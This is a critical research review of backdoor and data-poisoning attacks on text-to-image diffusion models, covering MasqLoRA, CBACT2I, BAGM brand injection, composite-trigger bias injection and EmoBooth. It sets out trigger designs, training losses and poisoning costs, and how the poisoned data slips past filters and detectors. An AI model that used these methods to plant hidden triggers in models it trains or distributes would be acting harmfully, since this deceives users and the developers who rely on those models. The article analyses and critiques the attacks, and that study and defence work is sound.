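The success rates are averages across the three targets, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 triggered pictures for each. On the larger SDXL model, MasqLoRA reached 99.6%. For clean prompts, its pictures differed from a harmless LoRA's about as much (LPIPS 0.118) as the failed attack's did (0.117). EvilEdit's lower CLIP score isn't a fair comparison because EvilEdit had no add-on trained to draw cars.

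Lyu and colleagues blame the failure of ordinary training on the limited capacity of low-rank changes, which they compare to a filter that smooths out sharp distinctions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the edit in the formula above adds a single column multiplied by a single row to each matrix, the lowest rank a change can have, and EvilEdit still separated "cool car" from "car" in their own test. It is more likely that a suitable low-rank change exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. MasqLoRA's file was also nearly twice the size of the failed one, although size alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 5.4% to 99.8%. When they removed the alignment loss, MasqLoRA's success rate was low again.

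The leak between similar phrases also occurs here. When Lyu and colleagues gave the alignment loss too much weight, "car" on its own began to produce cats. At the weight they chose, "car" produced normal results. But the alignment loss has no term that keeps "cool" unchanged, and they report no figures for prompts such as "a cool dog", so it is unclear whether the trigger is "cool car" or mostly "cool".

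For a second set of add-ons, which imitate artistic styles, the trigger was "high-quality" together with the name of the style. Lyu and colleagues tested six styles with six kinds of disturbing content, and success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1%. Many people add words like "high-quality" to every prompt in the hope of a better picture, so a user of one of these add-ons could see the disturbing content on the first day, and the add-on might quickly get a bad reputation. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would have reason to pick a less common word.

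People often load several add-ons together. With four backdoored object files, the success rate fell to 91.6%. With four style files, the rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5% and the CLIP score on clean prompts fell from 30.6 to 23.4, so users might notice a problem before they saw a target.

Lyu and colleagues propose an inspection that does not require generating images. A defender measures how similar the embeddings of "car" and "cool car" are in the base model, then again with the add-on loaded. A harmless add-on changes the similarity slightly, whereas MasqLoRA makes it drop sharply. The defender still has to guess the adjective, but testing a long list of common ones takes little computation. Researchers have since tested detectors on both "beautiful cat" and "cool car", for example in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues,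 2026).

### A personalized token and a forbidden word

A pair of words can also serve as a trigger that prevents misuse. Suppose a photographer publishes a Textual Inversion embedding of the Eiffel Tower so that others can put the tower into their own pictures. Someone could combine it with "on fire" to illustrate a false news report. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* proposes building a backdoor into the embedding before publishing it. The embedding's placeholder word then produces an unrelated picture when the prompt also contains a forbidden word, and works normally otherwise.

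Write $v$ for the placeholder's vector, $y(v)$ for a caption that contains it, $x$ for a picture of the tower, and $\ell$ for the ordinary training loss. For each forbidden phrase $w_i$, the owner chooses an unrelated picture $x_i$ and then solves

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_v \Big[\, \ell\big(y(v),\,x\big) + \sum_i \ell\big(y(v)+w_i,\;x_i\big) \Big]$$

The first term trains $v$ on the concept, and each further term trains it on one exception, with only $v$ changing. The paper puts the protection in $v$ because a person with bad intentions can download an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion, so removing concepts from the model wouldn't stop them.

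"On fire" without the placeholder gives the same picture as before, because only the placeholder's vector has changed. Pictures made with the placeholder alone are at risk, since that single vector has to describe the tower and also hold every exception. The paper warns that the exceptions compete with each other and can spoil these normal pictures.

Leakage to similar words would even be welcome here. The paper's example of misuse is the prompt "a photo of a burning $S_*$", where $S_*$ is the placeholder, while its example of a forbidden phrase is "on fire". An owner would want the exception for one to cover the other. But the same leakage could spoil a harmless picture of the tower with fireworks, so the owner has to choose between missing synonyms and annoying users. In the paper, the protection is also meant to work wherever the forbidden word appears in the sentence, which is a separate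 requirement from covering synonyms.

The protection applies only to that one embedding. Anyone with a few photographs of the Eiffel Tower can train a new embedding that has no exceptions, so the protection makes more sense for a concept whose pictures only the owner has.

### Two tampered parts

The remaining case depends on a combination of model parts rather than words. Developers sometimes take a text encoder from one source and a denoising network from another, such as an encoder that handles anime terms and a network that produces images in a particular style. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* describes CBACT2I, an attack that tampers with both parts and is meant to stay dormant unless a developer combines them.

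When the prompt contains the trigger, the tampered encoder adds an artificial mark to the prompt's embeddings and leaves them otherwise unchanged. The tampered network is trained to draw the target when it receives this mark. The backdoor needs both tampered parts, because a clean encoder never adds the mark and a clean network has not been trained to respond to it. Each part also has its own loss term to keep its behavior otherwise normal.

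The paper places the mark in the first vector of the sequence. This is puzzling, because each vector in CLIP's text encoder depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the first vector can't depend on a trigger that comes later in the prompt. The results suggest that some signal from the trigger is still passed on, though perhaps not in the way the paper describes.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two triggers, a Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin letter and the word "McDonald". The results table labels one trigger "rare words", which apparently means "McDonald", although the text recommends that word because it is common. The targets were one fixed cartoon picture and Van Gogh's style. For the fixed picture, the paper measures success by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical images.

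| Tampered parts | Trigger | Similarity to the fixed picture | Success, Van Gogh style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network only | not stated | 0.11 | not reported |
| Both | "McDonald" | 0.95 | 93.85 |
| Both | Cyrillic "a" | 0.94 | 94.24 |

Image quality on clean prompts fell only slightly, with FID rising from 17.12 to at most 18.24. The attack also worked with variants of both parts, and the similarity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 across nine combinations of encoder and network.

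The similarity of 0.11 is good evidence that the tampered network does nothing by itself, though the paper doesn't give the score for an untouched model, which would show how similar two unrelated pictures are. This result was also easier to achieve, since a clean encoder hasn't been trained to produce the mark. Pairing a tampered encoder with a clean network is less certain to be harmless, because the network receives an embedding unlike anything from its training and might draw something strange. For that case, the paper shows only sample pictures, in which the backdoor stays inactive. The FID of 17.44 it reports was measured on clean prompts, where the mark shouldn't appear.

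Because the attack needs both parts, a developer who downloads only one is safe, and the attack will reach fewer people than a single tampered file would. The paper treats this as an acceptable trade-off for control over whom the attack affects. Testing a downloaded encoder with a trusted network, or a downloaded network with a trusted encoder, can give a clean result even when the tester types the right trigger. A defender therefore has to test the same combination of parts that people will run.

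## Common words that add a brand or a bias

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, built backdoors that add a brand to images when the prompt contains a common word. The triggers "burger", "coffee" and "drink" add McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola branding respectively. These backdoors are harder to notice than one that turns "a beautiful cat" into a zebra, because a person who types "a cup of coffee" and gets coffee in a Starbucks cup may think nothing of it. They imagine a fast-food company that pays the maker of an image generator to put its branding into pictures of burgers. Users would then type the trigger whenever they asked for a picture of a burger.

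*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) uses the same words and brands and calls natural-language triggers essential because people write the prompts. It also describes "extreme bias" models, whose output can be skewed with or without the trigger, so they don't have a backdoor in the usual sense.

### Three places to add a brand

Vice et al. added the brand at three points in the model. Their "surface" attack is code that searches the list of tokens for the trigger and either inserts the brand's tokens before or after it or replaces it with them. The text encoder then receives something like "McDonald's burger". The token remapping by He et al. could only replace a word, whereas this attack can also keep it.

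The "shallow" attack retrains the text encoder, and the "deep" attack retrains the denoising network. Both use branded stock photographs labelled with the everyday word, so the model learns, for example, that "burger" means a McDonald's burger.

They tested all three attacks on Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, and evaluated about 21,000 pictures. The prompts were MS-COCO captions that mention a burger, coffee or a drink. An untouched copy of CLIP classified each picture as the branded product, the ordinary product or something else, and an attack succeeded if the picture was classified as the branded product. They also used BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each picture, and counted how often the brand's name appeared in the description.

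| Model | Part changed | Success (%) | Brand named in caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Token list | 47.2 | 11.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | 87.9 | 39.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | Denoising network | 75.7 | 25.0 |
| Kandinsky | Token list | 69.8 | 20.5 |
| Kandinsky | Text encoder | 68.7 | 25.1 |
| Kandinsky | Denoising network | 59.8 | 29.0 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Token list | 87.5 | 34.3 |
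| DeepFloyd-IF | Text encoder | 71.4 | 17.1 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Denoising network | 66.8 | 7.8 |

Judging by the increases that Vice and colleagues report, CLIP also found the brands in pictures from the untouched models, in about 14% of Stable Diffusion's, 17% of Kandinsky's and 22% of DeepFloyd-IF's. The two attacks that retrained part of Stable Diffusion raised this share more than fivefold, and the others raised it three- or fourfold. Their abstract gives the fivefold increase for the backdoors as a whole.

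Inserting the brand's tokens worked best on DeepFloyd-IF. Vice and colleagues conclude that this model had already seen the brands in training, so an attacker only needs to mention them.

To check whether the pictures still showed the product the user had asked for, they measured the share that CLIP classified as either the ordinary or the branded product. This share ranged from 87% to 99%, but a logo without a burger could count too, so a high share doesn't prove that the burger was still there. The share was also higher under every attack than for the untouched Stable Diffusion, where it was about 75%. This may be because many of the captions mention a drink only in passing, and the tampered models made it more prominent. If so, the rest of the scene may have been rendered less faithfully, which they didn't measure.

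On prompts without a trigger, the average CLIP score changed by at most 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't report separate results for related words such as "tea" or "sandwich", where damage would be most likely.

### Pairs of words that add a bias

*Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) adds a social or political bias using triggers that pair a noun with a verb or an adjective, because people often use such words together. When a prompt contains both "doctor" and "reading", for example, the model should usually draw a doctor with dark skin. The picture still shows a doctor reading, as the user asked.

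The attack works through the training data. A language model writes descriptions that contain both trigger words and the bias, and the image generator Midjourney generates images from them. The attacker then deletes the bias from the captions, so a picture of a Black doctor reading has a caption that mentions only a doctor reading. The training set also includes ordinary pictures whose captions contain just one of the two words. These pictures serve the same purpose as a stay-normal term, and adding more of them made either word alone less likely to produce the bias.

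Naseh and colleagues tested five targets. An expanded version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024), added a sixth, a yellow wall. They used Stable Diffusion 2 for the doctor, the top hat and the yellow wall, and SDXL for the rest. For each condition, they generated 20 pictures from each of 300 prompts and had LLaVA, a vision-language model, answer a yes-or-no question about every picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the target, with the untouched model's percentage in brackets.

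| Trigger and target | Both words | First word only | Second word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" + "reading", dark skin | 80.8 (18.2) | 33.9 (16.6) | 31.1 (9.8) |
| "Einstein" + "writing", top hat | 47.4 (6.9) | 13.4 (7.8) | 6.4 (5.4) |
| "Chinese" + "eating", old person | 68.8 (44.0) | 42.6 (32.1) | 29.8 (23.1) |
| "professor" + "cinematic", woman | 68.5 (8.6) | 59.7 (14.7) | 38.0 (15.8) |
| "president" + "writing", bald with a red tie | 64.6 (12.0) | 18.6 (8.5) | 1.0 (0.3) |
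| "president" + "writing", yellow wall | 50.2 (13.5) | 20.4 (19.4) | 22.9 (20.4) |

When the prompt contained neither word, the tampered models' rates were at most 1.9 percentage points above the untouched models'.

The "professor" backdoor barely depends on pairing that word with "cinematic". "Professor" alone produced a woman in 59.7% of pictures, and adding "cinematic" raised this by only nine percentage points. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that one trigger word can produce the bias by itself. The bald president backdoor comes much closer to requiring its words in combination.

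The figures for dark skin may also be a little too high for both the tampered and the untouched model. LLaVA checked the images for "a dark-skinned person", who could be a patient rather than the doctor.

These rates are lower than those of most object-swapping attacks, but Naseh and colleagues argue that an attacker should aim for a clear increase short of 100%, because users would notice a feature that appeared in every picture. Their results show how hard this is to control. When they generated 1,000 pictures from a single prompt for each target, 94% showed the bias on average, and for some targets all of them did. People often generate several pictures from one prompt, so a user could see the same top hat again and again.

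### Scale, cost and persistence

In the published version of their paper, Naseh and colleagues (2025) report more than 200,000 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models. The first version claimed over a million images. They say the poisoned images for one backdoor cost \$10 to \$15, plus \$2.80 for the language model that wrote the descriptions. These figures exclude computing time for training, which the attacker wouldn't pay for if someone else collected the images from the web and trained on them.

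They simulated that case by hiding 400 poisoned pictures in training sets of up to 200,000, a share as low as 0.2%. The bias remained well above the untouched model's level. But they fine-tuned an existing model, and the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened the bias but didn't remove it.

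### Tests of whether anyone would notice

CLIP scores hardly changed. With both trigger words in the prompt, the tampered model's score stayed within 0.13 points of the untouched model's, with scores around 20. This is expected, because the prompt doesn't mention skin color or hats, so both models' pictures fit it.

The poisoned training data is hard to filter for the same reason. Before any selection, about 78% of the generated pictures matched their captions closely enough to meet the threshold for LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned pictures. The doctor pictures matched their captions, yet *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* claimed the first clean-label attack two years later. That claim seems to depend on a narrower definition, perhaps one that requires the added noise.

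There is much less evidence about what people notice. Naseh and colleagues had people judge 500 pictures, but only to check LLaVA's answers, which agreed with theirs 97.6% of the time for skin color and 90.4% for the top hat. This shows that people can see a top hat when they are looking for one, but not whether an ordinary user would find it suspicious.

Vice and colleagues didn't test people. Their captioning results come closest to testing whether someone would notice the brands without being asked, because the BLIP captioning model was given no question about brands. Its captions named them for at most 39% of the pictures. But the researchers limited each caption to the length of the original prompt, which left little room for details, and a person can recognize a logo without mentioning it.

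### Does a common trigger need a modest target?

Both groups argue that an attacker who chooses a common trigger should make only a modest change to the picture. Many people will see the results, and pictures that contradict their prompts will soon draw complaints. Naseh and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a fluffy dog. A cat would be an obvious error, but a dog that is nearly always the same breed would not. Vice and colleagues similarly say that an attack that produces irrelevant pictures would become unworkable once a person looks at them.

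This claim is about how long a backdoor stays hidden, not about what a model can learn. In Wang and colleagues' work, "beautiful cat" produced a zebra every time, so a model can easily tie common words to a drastically different image.

The unchanged CLIP scores support the claim that a picture can carry a bias and still fit its prompt. The related claim that people would quickly notice and report a swapped object is plausible but untested, because neither group gave people modest and drastic targets to compare.

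Vice and colleagues came close to varying the trigger's frequency while keeping the target fixed. In a separate experiment on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, they tied the same three brands to the rare strings "C47", "7R33" and "81K3", which are "cat", "tree" and "bike" with digits for some letters. They put these strings into captions about cats, trees and bikes. The success rate was 87.0%, compared with 87.9% for the common words.

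So rarity seems to make little difference to whether this backdoor works. But the triggers differ in more than frequency, because a burger has a natural connection to McDonald's and "C47" has none. The untouched model also already produced some branded pictures for the common words, but presumably hardly any for prompts about cats. *VillanDiffusion* tried rare and common triggers with the same fixed pictures, and likewise measured only whether the target appeared.

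Researchers could test this argument by putting the same common trigger in two models, one with a modest target and one with a swapped object, and counting how many users complain about each. They could then repeat the test with a rare trigger. If the argument is right, the choice of target should affect the number of complaints much more for the common trigger.

A trigger made of common words can also be rare. Naseh and colleagues found each of their original five word pairs at most eight times in about 7 million Midjourney prompts. So few people would see the result that even a drastic target might go unreported for a while. The argument therefore applies better to "coffee" than to the pair "doctor" and "reading".

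### Bias without tampering

A speed limit sign drawn for "stop sign" is an obvious error, but to detect a bias, a tester has to compare rates over many pictures. SDXL without a backdoor already drew an old person for 44% of the prompts with "Chinese" and "eating", so a single picture of an old man eating noodles isn't evidence of a backdoor.

Testing a known pair is fairly easy. By a standard sample-size calculation, distinguishing 44% from 69% takes about 60 independent pictures from each model (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). Finding an unknown pair is much harder. Naseh and colleagues point out that 1,000 common words can be combined into a million pairs, or about half that if order doesn't matter. Testing 500,000 pairs with 60 pictures per pair would take 30 million pictures from each model, and about 25,000 harmless pairs would look suspicious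 by chance.

Even a real difference between two models' outputs doesn't prove tampering. *Backdooring Bias* cites earlier work which found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion represent groups of people in different proportions, so comparing a suspect model with another clean model proves little. An effect that appears only when words are combined isn't proof either. *How Bias Binds*, by Li, Chang and Chen, gives the example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where the hat may make a model more likely to draw a woman.

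Ordinary fine-tuning can also change these rates. Naseh and colleagues compared their tampered models with the original ones, not with copies fine-tuned on a similar number of harmless Midjourney pictures. Some of the increase in old people or women could therefore come from biases in Midjourney's pictures. Such biases are much less likely to explain the top hats. None of the 88 captions in LAION-400M that contain both "Einstein" and "writing" belonged to a picture of Einstein in a top hat, so the hat can be strong evidence of tampering even though it fits the prompt.

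It may be unclear who is responsible when a brand's logo appears too often, because the logo could come from an attacker, the training pictures or a paid arrangement. Vice and colleagues note that Google had already shown it could place advertisements in AI-generated search results.

Naseh and colleagues also tried a defence for someone who already knows the trigger. They took 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun, and sorted the latents into two clusters. For the doctor backdoor, they report a split of 28.1% and 70.2% for the triggered prompts, compared with 42.6% and 58.7% in the untouched model. The untouched model's split is also uneven, so a defender without a clean copy would have trouble interpreting the result.

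*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, 2025) describes biases that have no fixed visual feature and take different forms in different scenes. A tester therefore can't find them by looking for one object, such as a top hat, or one skin color. The attack computes a general direction for the bias in the prompt embedding space and adjusts it to each prompt, without retraining the model.

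## Emotion words as a trigger

Most of the backdoors so far respond to particular strings, so an attacker who chose "sad" as the trigger would miss anyone who asked for a "doleful" or "sorrowful" dog instead. In *EmoAttack*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the emotion itself the trigger, so that any word for sadness would produce the attacker's picture.

The EmoAttack paper argues that people express their feelings in the words they choose, and that a model which responds to gloomy words with violent pictures could make an unhappy user feel worse. EmoAttack is the paper's name for this kind of attack, and EmoBooth is its method for carrying it out. As with "coffee" and "burger", users type the trigger themselves, but the resulting pictures are much more disturbing than a logo.

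### One synonym or all of them

Wei and colleagues first tried DreamBooth, using disturbing pictures captioned "a sad dog on the grass". In their samples, the model drew a disturbing picture for that exact prompt but an ordinary dog for "a doleful dog on the grass".

The researchers then repeated the training with the same pictures and a different synonym each time. The model responded to the synonyms, but it also generated the target for a neutral prompt about a dog.

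They attribute the first failure to DreamBooth linking the target to a single phrase, but they don't explain the second. It probably happened because the emotion word changed from round to round while the rest of the caption stayed the same, so the network could learn to draw the target whenever a caption contained "dog on the grass". DreamBooth's own loss term for preserving normal outputs wouldn't help much, because it covers only a bare phrase such as "a dog".

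A backdoor can work on a synonym of its trigger without extra training. In the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, a backdoor trained on "dog" also worked on "puppy", at least in one sample picture. "Doleful" is a much rarer word than "puppy", and the text encoder may have learned less about it. A more common synonym such as "unhappy" might have triggered the first model's backdoor without extra training.

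### An emotion as a cluster of sentences

EmoBooth starts by collecting many ways to express one emotion. The attacker asks ChatGPT for sentences that each contain the chosen subject, such as "dog", and a word for the chosen emotion, such as "pessimistic" or "despondent". CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. A clustering method called K-means then groups the embeddings and finds the centre. If there is only one group, the centre is simply the average. With $F_i$ for the embedding of sentence $i$ and $H$ for the number of sentences,

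$$F_c = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} F_i$$

The average makes a good representative of the group because

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_i - F_j \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_i - F_c \rVert^2$$

when $i$ and $j$ are two sentences drawn at random. In other words, the squared distance from a sad sentence to the centre is on average half the squared distance to another sad sentence.

The attacker picks points near the centre and uses a decoder trained to turn them back into text. These sentences become the captions for the target pictures.

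The attacker uses the cluster only to prepare the captions. The finished model is an ordinary denoising network that has learned from many captions that share one emotion. It does not store the cluster's centre, and it has no step that measures how sad a prompt is.

It is unclear how much the clustering contributes, because Wei and colleagues don't compare it with training directly on ChatGPT's sentences. Those sentences might even be more varied than texts decoded from points around one average. Wei and colleagues did find that using more sentences improved the triggered pictures but made the clean ones worse. This suggests that the amount of text matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the clustering.

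### Captions with the emotion removed

For each emotional caption $y^{+}$, the attacker makes a neutral copy $y^{0}$ by deleting the emotion words. For example, "a doleful dog on the grass" becomes "a dog on the grass". The attacker then pairs the emotional caption with a target picture $g$ and the neutral one with a normal picture $x$.

Each training step uses one of the two pairs, chosen at random. Write $\ell$ for the ordinary training loss on a caption and a picture, $q$ for the probability of choosing the neutral pair, and $x_{\text{dog}}$ for a picture that the untouched model drew for "a dog". Then

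$$L = \begin{cases} \ell(y^{+},\,g) + \lambda\,\ell(\text{"a dog"},\,x_{\text{dog}}) & \text{with probability } 1-q \\[4pt] \ell(y^{0},\,x) + \lambda\,\ell(\text{"a dog"},\,x_{\text{dog}}) & \text{with probability } q \end{cases}$$

Averaged over many steps, this is the usual weighted sum of an attack term and terms that preserve normal behavior. More importantly, the two captions in a pair differ only in their emotion words. The network can't reduce both losses by responding to "dog" or "grass", so it has to use the emotion words to tell the cases apart. This addresses the problem that arose when DreamBooth learned several synonyms in turn. Zhai and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding fragments of "I love diffusion" to their normal training prompts.

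The neutral captions protect sentences that mention dogs but not sadness. No part of the loss protects sad sentences about other subjects, so "a sad clown" or "a gloomy street" might also change after the attack.

### Two kinds of target

Wei and colleagues built a dataset of target pictures called Emo2Image, which has 70 cases. Each case has a few very similar pictures, so that the model learns one consistent target. They took most of the pictures from image search engines and an image-sharing site, and generated the ones that show people. The cases cover 11 distressing situations, including war, bullying and natural disasters. Each situation is paired with a group of people it might particularly hurt, such as war veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers have to apply for access to the data or code.

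In the "unmatched" part of the dataset, one of two, the target doesn't have to fit the prompt. Someone who asks for a sad dog gets a disturbing picture of something else. VillanDiffusion also replaces the whole picture, but it reproduces one fixed image, whereas EmoBooth learns from several images and generates new variations.

In the "matched" part, the picture still shows the requested subject, but in a violent or frightening setting. For example, someone who asks for a sad dog gets a dog in a war zone. This attack is closer to the brand and bias backdoors.

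Wei and colleagues also suggest using the method to help people, for example by showing a comforting picture to a depressed person who writes a sad prompt. Their evidence for what they describe as "therapeutic effects" is a set of sample pictures, and they didn't test whether anyone felt better.

### What a clean model draws for "sad"

A model without a backdoor already changes its pictures when a prompt contains "sad". If an attacker's matched target is a dog in a desolate place, one of the 11 situations, a clean model might draw something similar for "an isolated dog". A fair test has to measure how much the backdoor adds to this existing effect.

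The emotion a picture shows can differ from the emotion it evokes in viewers. *EmoGenie* (2026), a benchmark of 6,400 pictures from eight text-to-image models, uses separate sets of prompts for expressed and evoked emotion because the two depend on different visual cues. The prompt "a sad dog" describes a dog that looks sad. EmoBooth's targets are meant to distress the viewer, and the dog in them could have any expression. A reviewer who checks the pictures only for sadness could therefore overlook the distressing content, which is the more important change.

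Clean models differ in how strongly they respond to emotion words. Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, compared the emotions evoked by prompts with those evoked by the resulting images. They found that Stable Diffusion models produced too many fearful images whatever the prompt, although they warn that matching emotions between text and images is hard. If they are right, some disturbing images will appear without any backdoor.

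*Position* (2025), a paper about models trained to satisfy popular taste, found that Flux models usually drew a neutral or even happy face when asked for one with a negative emotion. DanceFlux, which had a lot of this training, failed on most negative emotions. Flux Krea and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large followed such prompts much better. *EPIG* (2026) adds that prompts about emotions are often vague and that diffusion models interpret them inconsistently.

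So the most useful comparison is with an untouched copy of the same model, given the same emotional prompts, because a tester can't rely on a general idea of what "sad" should look like. Wei and colleagues show pairs of sample pictures from the two models, but their main results don't include the untouched model's scores.

### Results against two other attacks

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, five sets of target pictures for each scenario, and three emotions (sad, angry and isolated). Wei and colleagues compared EmoBooth with two personalization-based attacks. They implemented the first, concept censorship, with DreamBooth and used one emotion word per emotion as the trigger. The second was the Textual Inversion attack of Huang and colleagues, whose triggers here combined a negative word with an object.

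They measured the CLIP similarity between the triggered and target pictures. The table averages their scores over the five sets in each scenario.

| Target and emotion | EmoBooth | Concept censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched, sad | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Unmatched, angry | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Unmatched, isolated | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Matched, sad | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Matched, angry | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Matched, isolated | 0.79 | 0.74 |

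EmoBooth came closer to the target in every row, but its lead was much smaller for matched targets, because even a failed attack then produces a dog and every method scores fairly well. When the target is unmatched, a failed attack produces a dog where the target shows something else, and CLIP easily detects the difference.

The Textual Inversion attack averaged between 0.50 and 0.55 for unmatched targets. For matched targets, it came within 0.05 of EmoBooth for all three emotions in one set, but was 0.21 to 0.28 behind in another.

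These scores may also roughly indicate what an unmodified model would score. Textual Inversion doesn't affect prompts without its new token, so if most of the test prompts used other synonyms, its scores mostly measure normal pictures. In the set where it came closest, normal pictures could then score more than 0.75, and EmoBooth's 0.81 for "sad" would be a small improvement.

Both competing attacks were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for a single trigger string. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no earlier method was designed for this task. A stronger baseline would train on many synonyms at once, with neutral captions as a control, but without the clustering. Comparing EmoBooth with that baseline would show whether its way of representing an emotion justifies the added complexity.

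On clean prompts, EmoBooth's pictures were less similar to the normal pictures than concept censorship's were in three of the ten sets. The largest gap was in a matched set, where EmoBooth scored 0.588 and concept censorship scored 0.685. In the paper's table, EmoBooth's lower score is in bold there, although bold is supposed to mark the best result. In another matched set, concept censorship also came slightly closer to the target for "angry", with 0.860 against EmoBooth's 0.851.

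For one case, Wei and colleagues plotted 640 generated pictures by their similarity to the normal and the target pictures. With EmoBooth, pictures from neutral prompts were closer to the normal pictures, and pictures from emotional prompts were closer to the target, than with the other two attacks. The plot is useful because it shows individual pictures, but it can't show how the method behaves on the other 69 cases.

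### A score with chosen weights

Wei and colleagues combine their measurements into one number, which they call EmoAttack Capability. Write $C_{\text{text}}$ and $C_{\text{image}}$ for how well clean pictures match their prompts and the normal pictures, and $C^{+}_{\text{text}}$ and $C^{+}_{\text{image}}$ for how well triggered pictures match their prompts and the targets. The score is

$$\text{EAC} = \mu\,(C_{\text{text}} + C_{\text{image}}) + \nu\,C^{+}_{\text{text}} + \delta\,C^{+}_{\text{image}}$$

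| Target | $\mu$ | $\nu$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Matched | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The sign of $\nu$ changes because an unmatched target is supposed to ignore the prompt and a matched one to follow it. Scores from the two scenarios therefore aren't comparable.

EmoBooth scored higher than concept censorship in all ten sets. For unmatched targets, EmoBooth scored 0.74 to 0.82 and concept censorship scored 0.60 to 0.74. For matched targets, EmoBooth scored 0.58 to 0.65 and concept censorship scored 0.57 to 0.63, and the difference was less than 0.01 in two of those sets.

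The weights strongly favor similarity to the target. In the matched set with the large gap on clean prompts, EmoBooth lost 0.097 in similarity to the normal pictures, which lowered its combined score by only about 0.01. Its average gain of 0.082 in similarity to the target raised the score by about 0.05. If clean and triggered similarity had counted equally, concept censorship would have been slightly ahead in that set. An attacker who wants to stay hidden might well prefer equal weights, because users write plenty of prompts without sad words.

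### Why similarity isn't a success rate

A defender can't work out how often the backdoor fires from the average similarity, even with the standard deviation. In one unmatched set, EmoBooth's pictures for "sad" had an average similarity to the target of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Those figures would result if half of the pictures were identical to the target and scored 1.0, while the other half were normal and scored 0.50. They would also be about the same if 70% of the pictures scored 0.91 and the rest scored 0.37.

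The same result therefore fits a success rate of 50% or 70%, and other rates are possible if some pictures only partly resemble the target. Wei and colleagues mention that triggered outputs "occasionally resemble normal images" when the target is very different from the normal pictures, so the attack sometimes fails. They show eight pictures for each of several sentences to illustrate how often it succeeds, but they report no attack success rate. A yes-or-no classifier, such as other researchers used for objects and styles, would have measured the rate, at least for targets that are easy to recognize.

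In a user study, Wei and colleagues gave participants ten sets of pictures from the three attacks and collected 50 responses. The participants rated EmoBooth higher for violence and for agreement with the text, and about the same for naturalness. The questions mentioned violence, so participants were looking for it, and their answers can't show whether an ordinary user would suspect a backdoor.

The clean pictures also need a better comparison. Wei and colleagues used automatic quality measures to check how natural these pictures looked and found small losses in several sets, but those measures don't compare the pictures with the original model's.

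### Other emotions and repeated figures

The appendix extends the tests to six more emotions: annoyed, nervous, scared, happy, optimistic and enthusiastic. EmoBooth again got a higher combined score than concept censorship in every set. The positive emotions are more interesting because "happy" has no natural connection to a violent picture. If a happy trigger worked as well as a sad one, the emotion's meaning would probably matter little to the attack.

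Some of these figures appear more than once under different labels. In one set, the average similarities for annoyed, nervous and scared are 0.7928, 0.8635 and 0.8488, and a separate experiment with sad, angry and isolated gives the same three numbers. Another pair of sets shares 0.8082, 0.8617 and 0.8023. One of EmoBooth's results for positive emotions (0.7908, 0.8602 and 0.7809) is identical to a result for concept censorship with negative emotions.

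Three averages can't plausibly agree to four decimal places by chance, so somebody probably copied figures into the wrong tables. The revised paper also repeats the results for unmatched targets where the comparison with Textual Inversion on matched targets should be. The first version has the right figures.

A test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a related problem. The EmoBooth scores are new, but the concept censorship scores are the same as on version 1.4. Wei and colleagues apparently didn't rerun concept censorship, so the test compares attacks on two different base models. It still suggests that EmoBooth works on the newer model. The appendix's other claims need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

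### Does the model respond to emotion or to a list of words?

Saying that an emotion triggers a backdoor is a stronger claim than saying that several words do, because a model could learn to respond to "sad", "doleful" and "sorrowful" separately. Struppek and colleagues put 32 separate triggers into one text encoder.

The clearest way to distinguish the two would be to leave some synonyms out of the training captions and test only those. Wei and colleagues don't report such a test. ChatGPT wrote many sentences about sadness for the training, so they could easily have included all the common synonyms.

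Some prompts that only imply a negative emotion, such as one with the phrase "attack others", also produced the target in sample pictures. This hints that the trigger is broader than a list of emotion words. But "attack" is itself a violent word and may be close to the target in meaning, so the model may not have recognized any emotion.

False triggers are another way to test the claim. A backdoor that depended on sadness itself should not activate for "a dog that is not sad" or "a dog next to a sign that reads 'sad'", because neither prompt describes a sad dog. "A slightly disappointed dog" is harder to classify, since the attacker would have to decide how much sadness is enough to activate the backdoor. Wei and colleagues report no false trigger rates and no results for negation, mild emotion or quoted emotion words.

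The training procedure gives some reason to expect mistakes. The neutral captions contain no emotion words, so the model never sees such a word alongside a normal picture and has no example to teach it that "not sad" should be treated differently from "sad". If the neutral captions also contain few other adjectives, the model might learn to respond to unusual descriptions of a dog in general, and "a muddy dog" could trigger the backdoor.

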